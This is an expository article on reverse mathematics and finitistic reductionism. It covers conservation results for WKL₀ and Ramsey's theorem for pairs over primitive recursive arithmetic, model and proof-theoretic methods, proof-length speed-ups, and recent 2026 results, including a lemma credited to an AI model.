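| Stronger theory | Weaker theory | Sentences for which it is conservative | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | RCA₀ | Π¹₁ sentences | Leo Harrington |
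| RCA₀ | IΣ₁ | All sentences about numbers alone | Harvey Friedman |
| IΣ₁ | PRA | Π⁰₂ sentences | Charles Parsons |

Suppose that WKL₀ proves a Π⁰₂ sentence, such as "for every x there is a prime larger than x". The sentence has no set variables, so it counts as Π¹₁ with a vacuous "for every set X" in front. RCA₀ therefore proves it by Harrington's theorem, IΣ₁ proves it by Friedman's theorem, and PRA proves it by Parsons's theorem. Every Π⁰₁ sentence is also Π⁰₂, so this covers the sentences that mattered most for Hilbert's program. It also follows that WKL₀ does not prove Con(PRA).

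The chain gives conservation only for Π⁰₂ sentences because Parsons's theorem covers only those. IΣ₁ proves some instances of Σ₁ induction that PRA does not, and these have more alternations of "for all" and "there is" than a Π⁰₂ sentence allows.

### Models with the same numbers

The first two theorems in the table have proofs that use models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, a theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. To show that S is conservative over T, one can therefore start with a sentence that T does not prove, take a model of T in which it is false, and turn that model into a model of S in which the sentence is still false.

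A model of RCA₀ consists of a collection of "numbers", which need not be the ordinary ones, and a collection of sets of those numbers. By the second incompleteness theorem, RCA₀ + ¬Con(RCA₀) is consistent, so it has a model, and some number in that model satisfies the definition of "code of a proof of 0 = 1 in RCA₀". None of 0, 1, 2, … is such a code, so this number must be larger than all of them. Logicians call it a nonstandard number.

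The proof of Friedman's theorem starts with a model of IΣ₁, which has numbers but no sets, and adds as sets exactly the collections of numbers that have both a Σ₁ and a Π₁ definition. These are the model's version of the computable sets. The comprehension axiom of RCA₀ holds by the choice of sets, but Σ⁰₁ induction needs an argument, because a Σ⁰₁ formula may refer to the new sets. We can replace "n belongs to X" with the Σ₁ definition of X, and "n does not belong to X" with the Σ₁ definition of its complement. The result is equivalent to a Σ₁ formula about numbers, and the original model satisfies induction for such formulas. The numbers have not changed, so any sentence about numbers that was false in the original model is still false.

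### Harrington's argument

Harrington proved his theorem in 1977 but did not publish it. Simpson's book later included the proof, and Gao (2016) presents it lemma by lemma in *WKL0 and Finitistic Reductionism*.

Suppose RCA₀ does not prove "for every set X, φ(X)", where φ has only number quantifiers. Then some countable model M of RCA₀ contains a set A for which φ(A) is false. Harrington adds sets, but no numbers, to M until weak König's lemma holds. The truth of φ(A) depends only on the numbers, their addition and multiplication, and which of them belong to A. None of these change, so A is still a counterexample in the enlarged model, and WKL₀ does not prove the sentence either.

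The hard part is adding the sets. Let T be an infinite tree of 0-1 sequences that belongs to M but has no path in M. Kleene's computable tree is an example when M consists of the ordinary numbers and the computable sets. We want to add a path G through T to M, but induction can fail in the enlarged model if we choose G carelessly.

Adding a path to M can break induction. For example, suppose that M has nonstandard numbers, and take the tree of all 0-1 sequences. Since M is countable, we can pick from outside M an ordinary infinite sequence g₀ < g₁ < g₂ < … of its elements that eventually passes every element of M. Let G be the set of these gᵢ. Only finitely many of them, in the ordinary sense, lie below any given element of M, so every initial part of G is a sequence in M and G is a path through the tree. The Σ⁰₁ formula "G has at least n elements" is true for 0, and if it is true for n,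 it is true for n + 1. But it is false for every nonstandard n, so induction fails once G is added.

Harrington avoided this with a version of forcing, the technique that Paul Cohen had invented in 1963 to prove independence results in set theory. The construction approaches G through a shrinking sequence of trees

T = T₀ ⊇ T₁ ⊇ T₂ ⊇ …,

each of them infinite and each a member of M. A smaller tree has fewer paths, so it fixes more facts about G. Each step meets one requirement, and since M is countable, one can list all the requirements that are definable in M and meet them one after another.

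Some requirements fix the entries of G. For a given length b, the next tree must contain only sequences that agree on their first b entries. Any infinite tree has an infinite subtree of this kind, because there are only finitely many choices for the first b entries and at least one of them has continuations of every length. Together these requirements leave exactly one path.

Other requirements protect Σ⁰₁ induction. A Σ⁰₁ formula about G has the form "there is a j such that θ(a, G[j])", where G[j] is the sequence of the first j entries of G and θ is mechanically checkable, given the sets in M. For each b, the tree must decide the formula in advance for every a below b. That means that one of two things holds for each such a:

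- No sequence in the tree satisfies θ(a, ·). The formula is then false for a, whichever path G turns out to be.
- There is a length k such that every sequence of length k in the tree has an initial part satisfying θ(a, ·). The formula is then true for a, again whichever path G is.

One can always shrink an infinite tree T to meet this requirement. For any set s of numbers below b, let T_s contain the sequences in T that have no initial part satisfying θ(a, ·) for any a in s. When s is empty, T_s is T, which is infinite. Among the sets s for which T_s is infinite, choose one with as many elements as possible. Σ⁰₁ induction in M guarantees that such a set exists. If a is in s, the first alternative holds for T_s by construction. If a is below b but not in s, adding it to s would make the tree finite, because s is as large as possible. So from some length k on, every sequence in T_s has an initial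 part satisfying θ(a, ·), which is the second alternative.

Induction for G follows. Suppose the formula is true for 0, and its truth for any a implies its truth for a + 1, but it is false for some c. One of the trees has decided the formula for every a up to c, so the a up to c for which it is false form a finite set in M. This set has a least element, which is not 0. The formula is therefore true for the number just before the least element, and hence for the least element itself, a contradiction.

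Adding G to M, along with every set computable from G and the sets already in M, gives a model of RCA₀ in which T has a path. This model may contain new trees that have no path, so one repeats the construction, ordering the steps so that every tree that appears is eventually handled. The union of all these models satisfies weak König's lemma. It also satisfies Σ⁰₁ induction, since any one formula has only finitely many set parameters, and all of these are present at some stage.

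The paths can be chosen quite freely. Simpson, Tanaka and Yamazaki showed that for every countable model M of RCA₀, there is a model of WKL₀ that has the same numbers as M and shares only the computable sets of M with it. Weak König's lemma therefore implies that noncomputable sets exist without implying that any particular one does.

### A shorter route for Π⁰₂ sentences

In 1976 Friedman used models to prove that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences. Gao's proof goes directly from PRA to WKL₀. It changes the model's numbers, so the method establishes conservation only for Π⁰₂ sentences.

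Suppose that PRA does not prove "for every x there is a y such that θ(x, y)". Then some countable model of PRA has an element b for which no y satisfies θ(b, y), and an element c larger than f(b) for every primitive recursive function f. The numbers of a new model form an initial segment I of the old one that contains b but not c and has no largest element. The sets of the new model are the intersections with I of sets that are finite in the old model.

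Weak König's lemma holds in the new model. Suppose a tree in that model has a sequence of every length in I. The tree is the part within I of a set that is finite in the old model. That finite set must also contain a sequence of some length beyond I, along with all its initial parts. Otherwise the old model could define I as the lengths of the sequences that the set contains with all their initial parts, which induction in the old model rules out. The part of the long sequence that lies within I is an infinite path through the tree.

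Σ⁰₁ induction requires choosing the cut I so that any set whose size in the old model belongs to I has its elements in I bounded by a member of I. The construction handles the finite sets of the old model one at a time. A set with at most b elements divides the interval from b to c into at most b + 1 pieces. Because c is so far above b, at least one piece is still so wide that no primitive recursive function takes its lower end past its upper end. The construction continues inside that piece with the next set. The resulting model of WKL₀ still has no y with θ(b, y), so WKL₀ does not prove the Π⁰₂ sentence.

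### Rewriting proofs

A model construction shows that a PRA proof exists but does not produce it. Parsons's theorem has a proof of another kind, which rests on the likeness between Σ₁ induction and definition by recursion. Consider the sentence "for every x there is a y equal to 2ˣ". IΣ₁ proves it by induction. For x = 0, take y = 1. If y is right for x, then y + y is right for x + 1. The same steps define a function in PRA:

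f(0) = 1

f(S(x)) = f(x) + f(x)

Suppose an induction proves that for every x there is a y such that θ(x, y). The base case gives a number y₀ satisfying θ(0, y₀), and the induction step gives a function h that turns a suitable y for x into a suitable y for x + 1. The function f defined by f(0) = y₀ and f(S(x)) = h(x, f(x)) is primitive recursive, and PRA's quantifier-free induction shows that θ(x, f(x)) holds for every x.

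Real proofs, however, use lemmas with quantifiers, and a lemma may assert that something exists without giving a way to compute it, so one cannot simply read off h. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen found a method, cut elimination, that rewrites a proof so that it uses no lemmas more complicated than its axioms and conclusion require. One can then read off the functions from the rewritten proof.

In 1985 Wilfried Sieg used a Gentzen-style method to eliminate weak König's lemma as well. He gave a primitive recursive procedure that turns any WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₂ sentence into a PRA proof of the same sentence. A simplified case shows how to eliminate a path from a proof. Suppose a proof takes a path P through an infinite tree T and computes from P a number y with some checkable property. The computation uses only finitely many entries of P. Since each entry is 0 or 1, there is a number k such that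 the first k entries are enough for any path, and k can be calculated from the proof. A sequence of length k in T can therefore replace P, and T contains such a sequence because T is infinite.

Dinis and Ferreira, in *Interpreting weak König's lemma in theories of nonstandard arithmetic*, get the same effect by a different method. They work in a theory that separates "standard" numbers from others, and interpret the numbers of WKL₀ as the standard ones. If a tree has sequences of every standard length, an axiom called idealization gives a single 0-1 function that stays in the tree at every standard level, and this function serves as the path. A further translation removes the nonstandard axioms. They credit Ulrich Kohlenbach with the first proof of Friedman's theorem by functional interpretation, Gödel's technique for turning proofs into computable operations.

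For Hilbert's purposes, the procedure matters more than the models. Harrington's argument uses completed infinite structures and infinitely many successive choices, so someone who doubts infinite sets has no reason to accept its conclusion. The argument also doesn't construct the PRA proof. One can list all PRA proofs until the right one appears, but only the infinitary argument guarantees that the search will end, and it doesn't show how long the search will take.

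Sieg's procedure has a primitive recursive bound on its running time, and PRA itself proves that the output is always a PRA proof of the given sentence. Simpson points out that the same conclusion could have been drawn from the earlier work of Parsons and Harrington. Applied to the sentence 0 = 1, the result shows that PRA proves "if PRA is consistent, then WKL₀ is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, PRA cannot prove that WKL₀ is consistent without this condition, so the guarantee is relative to the finitary theory itself.

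### Computing the promised number

For a Π⁰₂ sentence, the conservation theorem yields a primitive recursive function as well as a proof. If PRA proves that for every x there is a y such that θ(x, y), then there is a primitive recursive function f for which PRA proves θ(x, f(x)).

This follows from a theorem that Jacques Herbrand published in 1930. All the axioms of PRA can be written without "there is". A proof in PRA that for every x some y satisfies θ(x, y) therefore yields finitely many terms t₁(x), …, tₙ(x) such that PRA proves that, for every x, at least one of them is such a y. Let f(x) be the first one that is. Checking the terms in order is a primitive recursive calculation, so f is primitive recursive.

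In effect, the function turns a Π⁰₂ sentence into a Π⁰₁ sentence, as Euclid's bound x! + 1 does for the sentence that there are infinitely many primes. If someone proved the twin prime conjecture in WKL₀, even using compactness or noncomputable sets, there would be a primitive recursive f such that, for every x, a pair of twin primes lies between x and f(x).

The result also shows what WKL₀ cannot prove. Define F₀(x) = x + 1, and let F₍ₙ₊₁₎(x) be the value obtained by starting with x and applying Fₙ a total of x + 1 times. Then F₁(3) = 7 and F₂(3) = 63, while F₃(3) has far too many digits to write out. Each Fₙ is primitive recursive. But the function that takes x to Fₓ(x), a relative of one that Ackermann published in 1928, eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. So WKL₀ does not prove the true Π⁰₂ sentence "for every x there is a y equal to Fₓ(x)". ACA₀ does prove it, because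 it allows induction on n for the statement that Fₙ has a value for every x.

In *Foundational and Mathematical Uses of Higher Types*, Kohlenbach (1999) considers an extracted bound that is merely primitive recursive much too complex, in most cases, to have any mathematical value, since even F₃ is primitive recursive. Mathematicians who want good bounds therefore study proofs in weaker systems, although Hilbert's program gives hardly any reason to go below PRA.

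Kohlenbach also points out that large classes of lemmas, such as Π⁰₁ sentences, have no effect on the extracted bound, however nonconstructive their own proofs are. For example, if a proof assumes Goldbach's conjecture, one can add the conjecture to PRA as an axiom with no existential quantifier, so Herbrand's theorem still applies. The extracted function is still primitive recursive, and its values are correct if the conjecture is true.

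### The cost in length

A PRA proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. Logicians measure the size of a proof by its number of symbols and ask how much that size can grow when the proof is translated into the weaker system. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, observe that prominent conservation theorems in arithmetic typically fit one of two patterns. Either an efficient algorithm translates every proof with at most polynomial growth in size, or the size can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

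The top two links in the chain follow the first pattern. For RCA₀ and IΣ₁, replacing each mention of a set with a definition, as in Friedman's theorem, adds little. For WKL₀ and RCA₀, the result comes from Jeremy Avigad, who showed in 1996 how to carry out Harrington's argument inside RCA₀. *Formalizing forcing* (Buchholtz 2011) describes the main result as an effective version of Harrington's theorem.

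RCA₀ cannot refer to the generic path G, since its axioms do not guarantee that G exists, but it can define what it means for an infinite tree to force a sentence, which is roughly that the sentence holds for every generic path through the tree. RCA₀ proves that the axioms of WKL₀ are forced and that the rules of inference lead from forced sentences to forced sentences. If RCA₀ proves that a Π¹₁ sentence is forced, it also proves the sentence itself. One can therefore translate a WKL₀ proof of a Π¹₁ sentence line by line into an RCA₀ proof. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂*, describe the outcome as conservativity "with no significant increase in the length of proofs". Petr Hájek had earlier obtained a similar result by interpreting WKL₀ in IΣ₁. Logicians have since used the forcing method to prove other results, including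 conservation theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs.

The last link, from IΣ₁ to PRA, is the one that can greatly lengthen proofs. Caldon and Ignjatović (2005), in *On mathematical instrumentalism*, proved that IΣ₁ has a "super-exponential speed-up" over PRA. Ignjatović had obtained the result in his 1990 Berkeley dissertation, *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs*, where he showed that it holds even for equations without variables. For any fixed height, there are theorems whose shortest PRA proof is longer than an exponential tower of that height built on the size of their IΣ₁ proof.

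The functions Fₙ show how such a gap can arise. We call n good if Fₙ(x) has a value for every x. IΣ₁ proves that 0 is good and that if n is good, so is n + 1, since Σ₁ induction shows that one can apply Fₙ any number of times. IΣ₁ cannot then prove by induction that every n is good, because "n is good" is not a Σ₁ formula. It can prove that any particular N is good in N steps, but there are much shorter proofs.

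A number n is very good if adding n to any good number gives a good number. The number 1 is very good, and the sum of two very good numbers is very good. So 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are very good, and IΣ₁ can prove in k steps, instead of 2ᵏ, that 2ᵏ is good. The property "2ⁿ is very good" also holds for 0 and passes from n to n + 1, so the argument can be repeated with this property in place of "good". Each round roughly doubles the length of the formulas and adds another exponential to N. After five rounds, IΣ₁ can prove that N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits, is good, and therefore that F_N(2) has a value.

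PRA has no such shortcut and must prove the same fact using functions it defines by nested recursion. Functions built from far fewer than N nested recursions grow too slowly to reach F_N(2), so a PRA proof needs about N definitions. For k rounds, N is a tower of height k, while the size of the IΣ₁ proof grows only about as fast as 2ᵏ.

The bound also applies to Sieg's procedure. A tower of exponentials whose height depends on the input is still a primitive recursive function, so the procedure can be primitive recursive and return proofs too long to store anywhere. A finitist would then often have to rely on the theorem that the PRA proof exists, without seeing the proof.

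Caldon and Ignjatović applied these bounds to mathematical instrumentalism, the view that infinitary mathematics is only a tool for proving finitary statements. Michael Detlefsen had defended Hilbert's program with a version of this view. An instrumentalist needs to explain why infinitary mathematics is worth using if it proves no new finitary statements, and a natural answer is that it makes proofs shorter. The bounds do not support that answer for sets. According to Caldon and Ignjatović, theories from reverse mathematics that formalize powerful mathematical principles have only polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁. Almost all the shortening comes from induction on statements with an unbounded quantifier, which IΣ₁ already has without mentioning sets. Ignjatović concluded in his dissertation that certain forms of instrumentalism are untenable.

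The conclusion depends on measuring usefulness by the number of symbols in a proof. A polynomial increase can be large in practice. If the size is squared, a proof of a million symbols becomes one of a trillion. The count also doesn't reflect how hard a proof is to find or follow, and a translated proof about what trees force is likely to be harder to follow than one that takes a path.

Logicians also disagree on what a speed-up implies about a conservation theorem. Le Houérou and Patey write that a theory with a large speed-up is arguably useful for the sentences in question, because it sometimes gives much shorter proofs. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues warn that a large speed-up may mean that the conservation theorem has little relevance in practice. Both remarks apply to IΣ₁ and PRA. Some IΣ₁ proofs are much shorter than any PRA proof of the same sentence, which makes them useful but also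 makes it unrealistic to expect to replace them all with PRA proofs.

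## How much mathematics is finitarily reducible

The conservation theorem for WKL₀ would be of little use to a finitist if WKL₀ proved hardly any more mathematics than PRA. Simpson met this worry with a list of theorems that WKL₀ proves:

- The Heine–Borel theorem holds for closed and bounded sets in space of any finite dimension.
- A continuous real function on a closed rectangle is uniformly continuous, has a Riemann integral and reaches a maximum.
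- Systems of ordinary differential equations have local solutions.
- The Hahn–Banach theorem holds for separable Banach spaces.
- Every countable commutative ring has a prime ideal.
- Every countable field has an algebraic closure, and any two of its algebraic closures are isomorphic.
- Every countable field in which −1 is not a sum of squares has a real closure, an extension with the same algebraic laws as the real numbers.

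Each item is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀. Prime ideals show how a single axiom about trees can have consequences in other areas of mathematics. A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the integers. An ideal is a nonempty set of the ring's elements that contains the sum of any two members and every multiple of each member. An ideal is prime if it does not contain 1 and no two elements outside it have a product inside it. In the integers, the multiples of 7 form a prime ideal, but the multiples of 6 do not, because 2 × 3 = 6.

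Textbooks usually find a prime ideal by taking a maximal one, which no larger ideal contains except the whole ring. But the existence of maximal ideals in all countable commutative rings is equivalent to ACA₀. To prove in WKL₀ that prime ideals exist, one lists the elements of the ring and records a 1 for each element in the ideal and a 0 for each element outside it. A violation of the definition of a prime ideal involves at most three elements, so it shows up in a finite part of the record. The finite records without a violation form a tree, and any infinite path through it is a prime ideal. It remains to prove that the tree is infinite. This approach fails for maximal ideals, because confirming that an element cannot be added to the ideal may take an unbounded search.

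The Hahn–Banach theorem looks even further from finitary reasoning. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of length and no missing limits, and it is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point. By the theorem, any bounded linear function on a subspace extends to the whole space with the same bound. The usual proof for arbitrary Banach spaces relies on the axiom of choice. Simpson cites the separable version as one of many results that at first seem highly set-theoretical but turn out not to be.

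Simpson also applied these results to number theory. Analytic number theorists study whole numbers using functions of a complex variable, and one of their main tools is contour integration, which integrates such a function along a curve in the complex plane. The properties of continuous functions on his list are enough to formalize contour integration in WKL₀. By conservation, PRA therefore proves every Π⁰₂ statement that has a proof by contour integration.

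A theorem that John Littlewood proved in 1914 has this form. The standard estimate li(y) for the number of primes up to y is too high in every table that anyone has computed, but Littlewood showed that beyond every x there is a y for which it is too low. The prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, has one more quantifier. For every margin of error, there is an N such that the estimate is within the margin for all x above N. Simpson's result therefore covers only versions that specify N. In the late 1940s, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, meaning one that avoids complex analysis. Simpson's result guarantees a proof in PRA, but that proof may be nothing like theirs.

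### Baire category and WKL₀⁺

WKL₀ apparently cannot prove some standard theorems about Banach spaces, so Simpson and his student D. K. Brown defined a stronger system, WKL₀⁺, that lies strictly between WKL₀ and ACA₀. Its additional axiom concerns collections of finite 0-1 sequences. Such a collection is dense if every finite 0-1 sequence has an extension in it. For each k, the sequences that contain k consecutive 1s form a dense collection, because any sequence can be extended by appending k 1s. Given an infinite list of dense collections defined by an arithmetical formula, the axiom provides a single infinite sequence with an initial part in each of them. In the example, this sequence contains arbitrarily long blocks of 1s, and an algorithm could produce such a sequence. The axiom adds something new when no algorithm can recognize the members of the collections. It is a strong version of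 the Baire category theorem, which analysts use to show that a space contains enough points.

Brown and Simpson used forcing to show that WKL₀⁺ is conservative over RCA₀ for Π¹₁ sentences. It follows that WKL₀⁺ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, and PRA can prove this conservation result. WKL₀⁺ proves that a continuous linear map from one separable Banach space onto another sends open sets to open sets (the open mapping theorem). It also proves the closed graph theorem, a related test for whether a linear map is continuous.

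Simpson hoped for still stronger systems that remain finitarily reducible. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) contains a candidate. In set theory, the Lévy–Montague principle guarantees that for any given formula, some set-sized part of the universe agrees with the whole universe on that formula. Adding a version of this principle to WKL₀ yields no new Π¹₁ sentences. But the proof assumes, on top of PRA, that whenever Z₂ proves that a number with some finitely checkable property exists, such a number does exist. This assumption implies the consistency of Z₂, which is what Hilbert wanted to prove. A proof from weaker assumptions may exist. Until someone finds one, a finitist has no reason to trust the stronger system, even though it is conservative over WKL₀.

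### The 85 percent estimate

Simpson estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics can be formalized in WKL₀, WKL₀⁺ or stronger systems that are conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences. He gave no count to support the figure and did not say whether it referred to theorems, papers or branches. The estimate also includes stronger systems that nobody had yet defined. It is an experienced logician's impression, and the list of theorems is better evidence.

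He considered the objection that WKL₀ and WKL₀⁺ do not prove many well-known theorems. He replied that Gödel's theorem and reverse mathematics show that many of these theorems are not finitarily reducible, so no finitarily reducible system could prove them. He took more seriously the objection that proofs in WKL₀ are sometimes much more complicated than the usual ones. But he thought the gap was no wider than the one between Leonhard Euler's calculus, which freely used infinitely small quantities, and Karl Weierstrass's later version, which replaced them with inequalities between ordinary numbers. Hilbert had held up Weierstrass's work as a model for his program.

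The comparison is fair with respect to the complexity of individual proofs. However, Weierstrass offered a general method that a student can learn once and apply throughout calculus, whereas Simpson's proof of the existence theorem for differential equations required a new idea to avoid the Ascoli lemma.

The other charge is that the reduction is piecemeal, with each theorem validated separately. Simpson answered that many branches of mathematics depend on a few key existence theorems. Once WKL₀ proves these theorems, or reasonable substitutes for them, the rest of each branch follows routinely. One of his examples is the Artin–Schreier solution of Hilbert's seventeenth problem, which WKL₀ can carry out. The problem asks whether a polynomial that never takes a negative value is always a sum of squares of quotients of polynomials. He admitted that his "plodding procedure" is less sweeping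 than Hilbert's plan and that a wholesale reduction of some large, easily identifiable part of mathematics would be better. Nobody knew whether one was possible, and he challenged his critics to find it.

### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

Since then, logicians have put the most effort into Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours (RT²₂), which neither implies WKL₀ nor follows from it. The theorem, which Frank Ramsey published in 1930, states that however the pairs of positive integers are coloured red and blue, there is an infinite set of integers whose pairs all have the same colour. Logicians call such a set homogeneous. For example, suppose a pair is red if the smaller number divides the larger, and blue otherwise. Then the powers of 2 form a homogeneous set because all their pairs are red, and the primes form another because all their pairs are blue.

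The usual proof picks numbers one at a time. In the example, 2 forms red pairs with infinitely many later numbers, 4, 6, 8 and so on, so we keep those and discard the rest. We then pick 4 and keep 8, 12, 16 and so on. If red leaves only finitely many numbers, we keep the blue partners instead. Each number we pick therefore forms pairs of a single colour with all later picks. That colour is the same for infinitely many of the picks, and these form a homogeneous set. At each step we have to know which colour leaves infinitely many numbers, and no algorithm can decide this in general. ACA₀ is strong enough to carry out the argument.

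David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman proved that Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors (RT²₂) is strictly weaker than ACA₀, and Jiayi Liu proved that it does not imply weak König's lemma (recounted in Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama, *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness*, 2026). But the conservation theorem for WKL₀ does not apply to RT²₂, so logicians had to determine its finitary consequences separately.

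In his 1987 dissertation, Jeffry Hirst gave a lower bound by proving that RT²₂ implies BΣ₂, the collection principle for Σ₂ formulas. Under BΣ₂, if every x below a has some y standing in a given Σ₂ relation to it, then there is a single b such that every x below a has such a y below b. Informally, the union of finitely many finite sets is finite. BΣ₂ is equivalent over RCA₀ to the infinite pigeonhole principle, which states that if we colour the numbers with finitely many colours, we use some colour infinitely often.

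To derive the pigeonhole principle from RT²₂, suppose we colour the numbers with k colours. We then colour a pair red if its two numbers have the same colour, and blue otherwise. For example, if we colour numbers by their remainder on division by 3, then {1, 4} is red and {1, 5} is blue. RT²₂ gives an infinite homogeneous set. Its pairs cannot all be blue, because among any k + 1 numbers two have the same colour. So they are all red, and every number in the set has the same original colour. Cholak (2026), in *Ramsey Theory and Bounding in Arithmetic*, shows that this reduction is uniform, meaning a fixed algorithm translates the problem into a colouring of pairs and translates the solution back.

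RT²₂ proves BΣ₂ and RCA₀ does not, so RT²₂, unlike weak König's lemma, has new consequences about numbers. BΣ₂ does not threaten finitary reducibility, because it is conservative over IΣ₁ for Π⁰₃ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". Peter Cholak, Carl Jockusch and Slaman had shown that every sentence about numbers that RT²₂ implies follows from IΣ₂, induction for Σ₂ formulas. But IΣ₂ proves Con(PRA), so their theorem left open whether RT²₂ also proves it, in which case RT²₂ would not be finitarily reducible.

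Patey and Yokoyama (2016) settled the question of whether RT²₂ is finitarily reducible by showing that it is. In *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, they proved that WKL₀ and RT²₂ together are conservative over IΣ₁ for Π⁰₃ sentences. By Parsons's theorem, the combined system is therefore conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences, so a finitarily reducible proof can use both RT²₂ and compactness.

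The result applies to proofs that computer programs halt. Consider a program with two counters, x and y, that stops when either reaches 0. At each step it either lowers x by 1, or lowers y by 1 and resets x to a new value. Between any two moments of a run, y has fallen if the program reset x, and x has fallen if it did not. If a run went on forever, we could colour each pair of moments red if y fell between them and blue otherwise. RT²₂ would then give infinitely many moments at which one counter keeps falling, which is impossible for a natural number. Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko based a general method for verifying programs on this argument. The statement that a program halts on every input is Π⁰₂, so if WKL₀ and RT²₂ together prove it, some primitive recursive function bounds the program's running time.

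### Replacing infinite sets with large finite ones

The proof that RT²₂ is finitarily reducible depends on a measure of the size of finite sets that varies with where they begin. A finite set of numbers is ω-large if at least m elements remain after we remove its least element m. So {3, 5, 8, 9} is ω-large, but {3, 5, 8} is not. A set is ω²-large if, after we remove its least element m, the rest contains m ω-large sets, one after another. In general, ωⁿ⁺¹-large sets are built from ωⁿ-large ones by the same rule. The interval from 3 to 38 is ω²-large, since 4 to 8, 9 to 18 and 19 to 38 are all ω-large. The shortest ω³-large interval starting at 3 ends at a number with more than 10³⁰ digits. Still, for each fixed n, a primitive recursive function gives the endpoint of an ωⁿ-large interval from any starting point, so PRA proves that ωⁿ-large sets exist.

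In *Some upper bounds on ordinal-valued Ramsey numbers for colourings of pairs* (2018), Kołodziejczyk and Yokoyama found an explicit finite version of RT²₂. If we colour the pairs from an ω³⁰⁰ⁿ-large set with two colours, some ωⁿ-large subset is homogeneous. This allows a more direct argument than Patey and Yokoyama's, which combined forcing with proof-theoretic methods.

The argument starts from the same model of PRA as the direct proof for WKL₀. This model has an element b such that no y satisfies θ(b, y), and an element c far above b. The interval from b to c is ωⁿ-large for every standard n, and therefore for some nonstandard n. We then go through the colourings that the model contains as finite sets, one at a time, passing to a large homogeneous subset for each.

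Each step divides the exponent by 300, but a nonstandard exponent stays nonstandard after any ordinary number of divisions, so the sets never become too small to continue. The steps also raise the set's least element. The numbers that eventually lie below it form an initial segment of the old model, and these are the numbers of the new model. Further steps make weak König's lemma hold in the new model, and every colouring in it has an unbounded homogeneous set. The new model therefore satisfies WKL₀ and RT²₂, and it still has no y with θ(b, y).

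### The exact arithmetical strength of RT²₂

Patey and Yokoyama's theorem answered the question that matters for Hilbert's program, but logicians also wanted to know whether every sentence about numbers that RT²₂ implies already follows from BΣ₂. Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama (2023), in *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs*, went one level further by proving that WKL₀ with RT²₂ is conservative over RCA₀ with BΣ₂ for ∀Π⁰₄ sentences. These sentences begin with "for every set X" and continue with four alternating quantifiers over numbers, starting with "for every".

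At this level, the construction with large sets has a new problem. To refute a ∀Π⁰₄ sentence, the new model must preserve a statement T of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", but the construction discards numbers and may remove a y required for some x. Le Houérou and colleagues therefore changed the definition of largeness. The blocks of a large set must now be far enough apart that, for every x up to the end of one block, a suitable y appears before the next block begins.

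The published version split RT²₂ into two simpler theorems, the Erdős–Moser theorem and the ascending-descending principle. The Erdős–Moser theorem concerns infinite tournaments, in which every two players meet once and one of them wins. It provides an infinite set of players among whom, whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. These players are then linearly ordered by who beats whom, and the ascending-descending principle provides an infinite sequence that only rises or only falls. The proof that large sets behave as required under the ascending-descending principle was flawed. A corrigendum proves the statement that depended on this claim directly for RT²₂, with different explicit bounds. The conservation theorem is unchanged.

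The remaining gap was smaller than it looked, because Marta Fiori-Carones and colleagues had shown that if conservation holds for ∀Π⁰₅ sentences, one level higher, then it holds for all Π¹₁ sentences. In the June 2026 version of their well-foundedness paper, Le Houérou and colleagues still called the full result a major open problem. They had proved it only by assuming that the ordering ε₀ has no infinite descending sequence, an assumption strong enough to prove the consistency of first-order arithmetic.

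Later in 2026, Hank Yu-Shiang Hwang proved the full result, that RT²₂ is Π¹₁-conservative over RCA₀ with BΣ₂. Together with Hirst's lower bound, this implies that the sentences about numbers that follow from RT²₂ are exactly those that follow from BΣ₂. Patey (2026), *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem*, a manuscript dated 21 October, cites Hwang's theorem only for context, by title and year, with no journal. Hwang's proof had therefore apparently not been refereed by a journal by then, and it was too recent for other logicians to have tested it much. The finitary reducibility of RT²₂ does not depend on Hwang's theorem.

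Patey's manuscript contains a similar theorem about words. Take the alphabet {a, b} and an infinite sequence of letters and variables, such as

a x₀ b x₀ x₁ a x₂ …

in which every variable appears and the last x₀ comes before the first x₁, and so on. Substituting letters for some of the variables and cutting the sequence before the next one gives finite words. Here, cutting at once gives "a", putting a for x₀ gives "aaba", and putting b for x₀ gives "abbb". The ordered variable word theorem, which Timothy Carlson and Simpson proved in 1984, states that for every colouring of all finite words with finitely many colours, some sequence of this kind yields only words of one colour. With a one-letter alphabet, a word is determined by its length, so the theorem reduces to the infinite pigeonhole principle and implies BΣ₂. Patey proved that it implies nothing more about numbers.

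A long-standing question concerns the theorem that if we colour the points of the full binary tree with finitely many colours, some set of points of a single colour itself branches like the full binary tree. RCA₀ with BΣ₂ does not prove it, but by Patey's result, adding the theorem as an axiom yields no new Π¹₁ consequences.

Patey credits a core lemma of his proof to Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic. The proof builds the required sequence in stages, much as Harrington built a path through a tree, and it has to settle in advance which of a finite list of Σ⁰₁ formulas will be true of the finished sequence. Settling them one at a time would take more induction than BΣ₂ provides. The lemma settles a whole list at once, provided that each formula implies the next.

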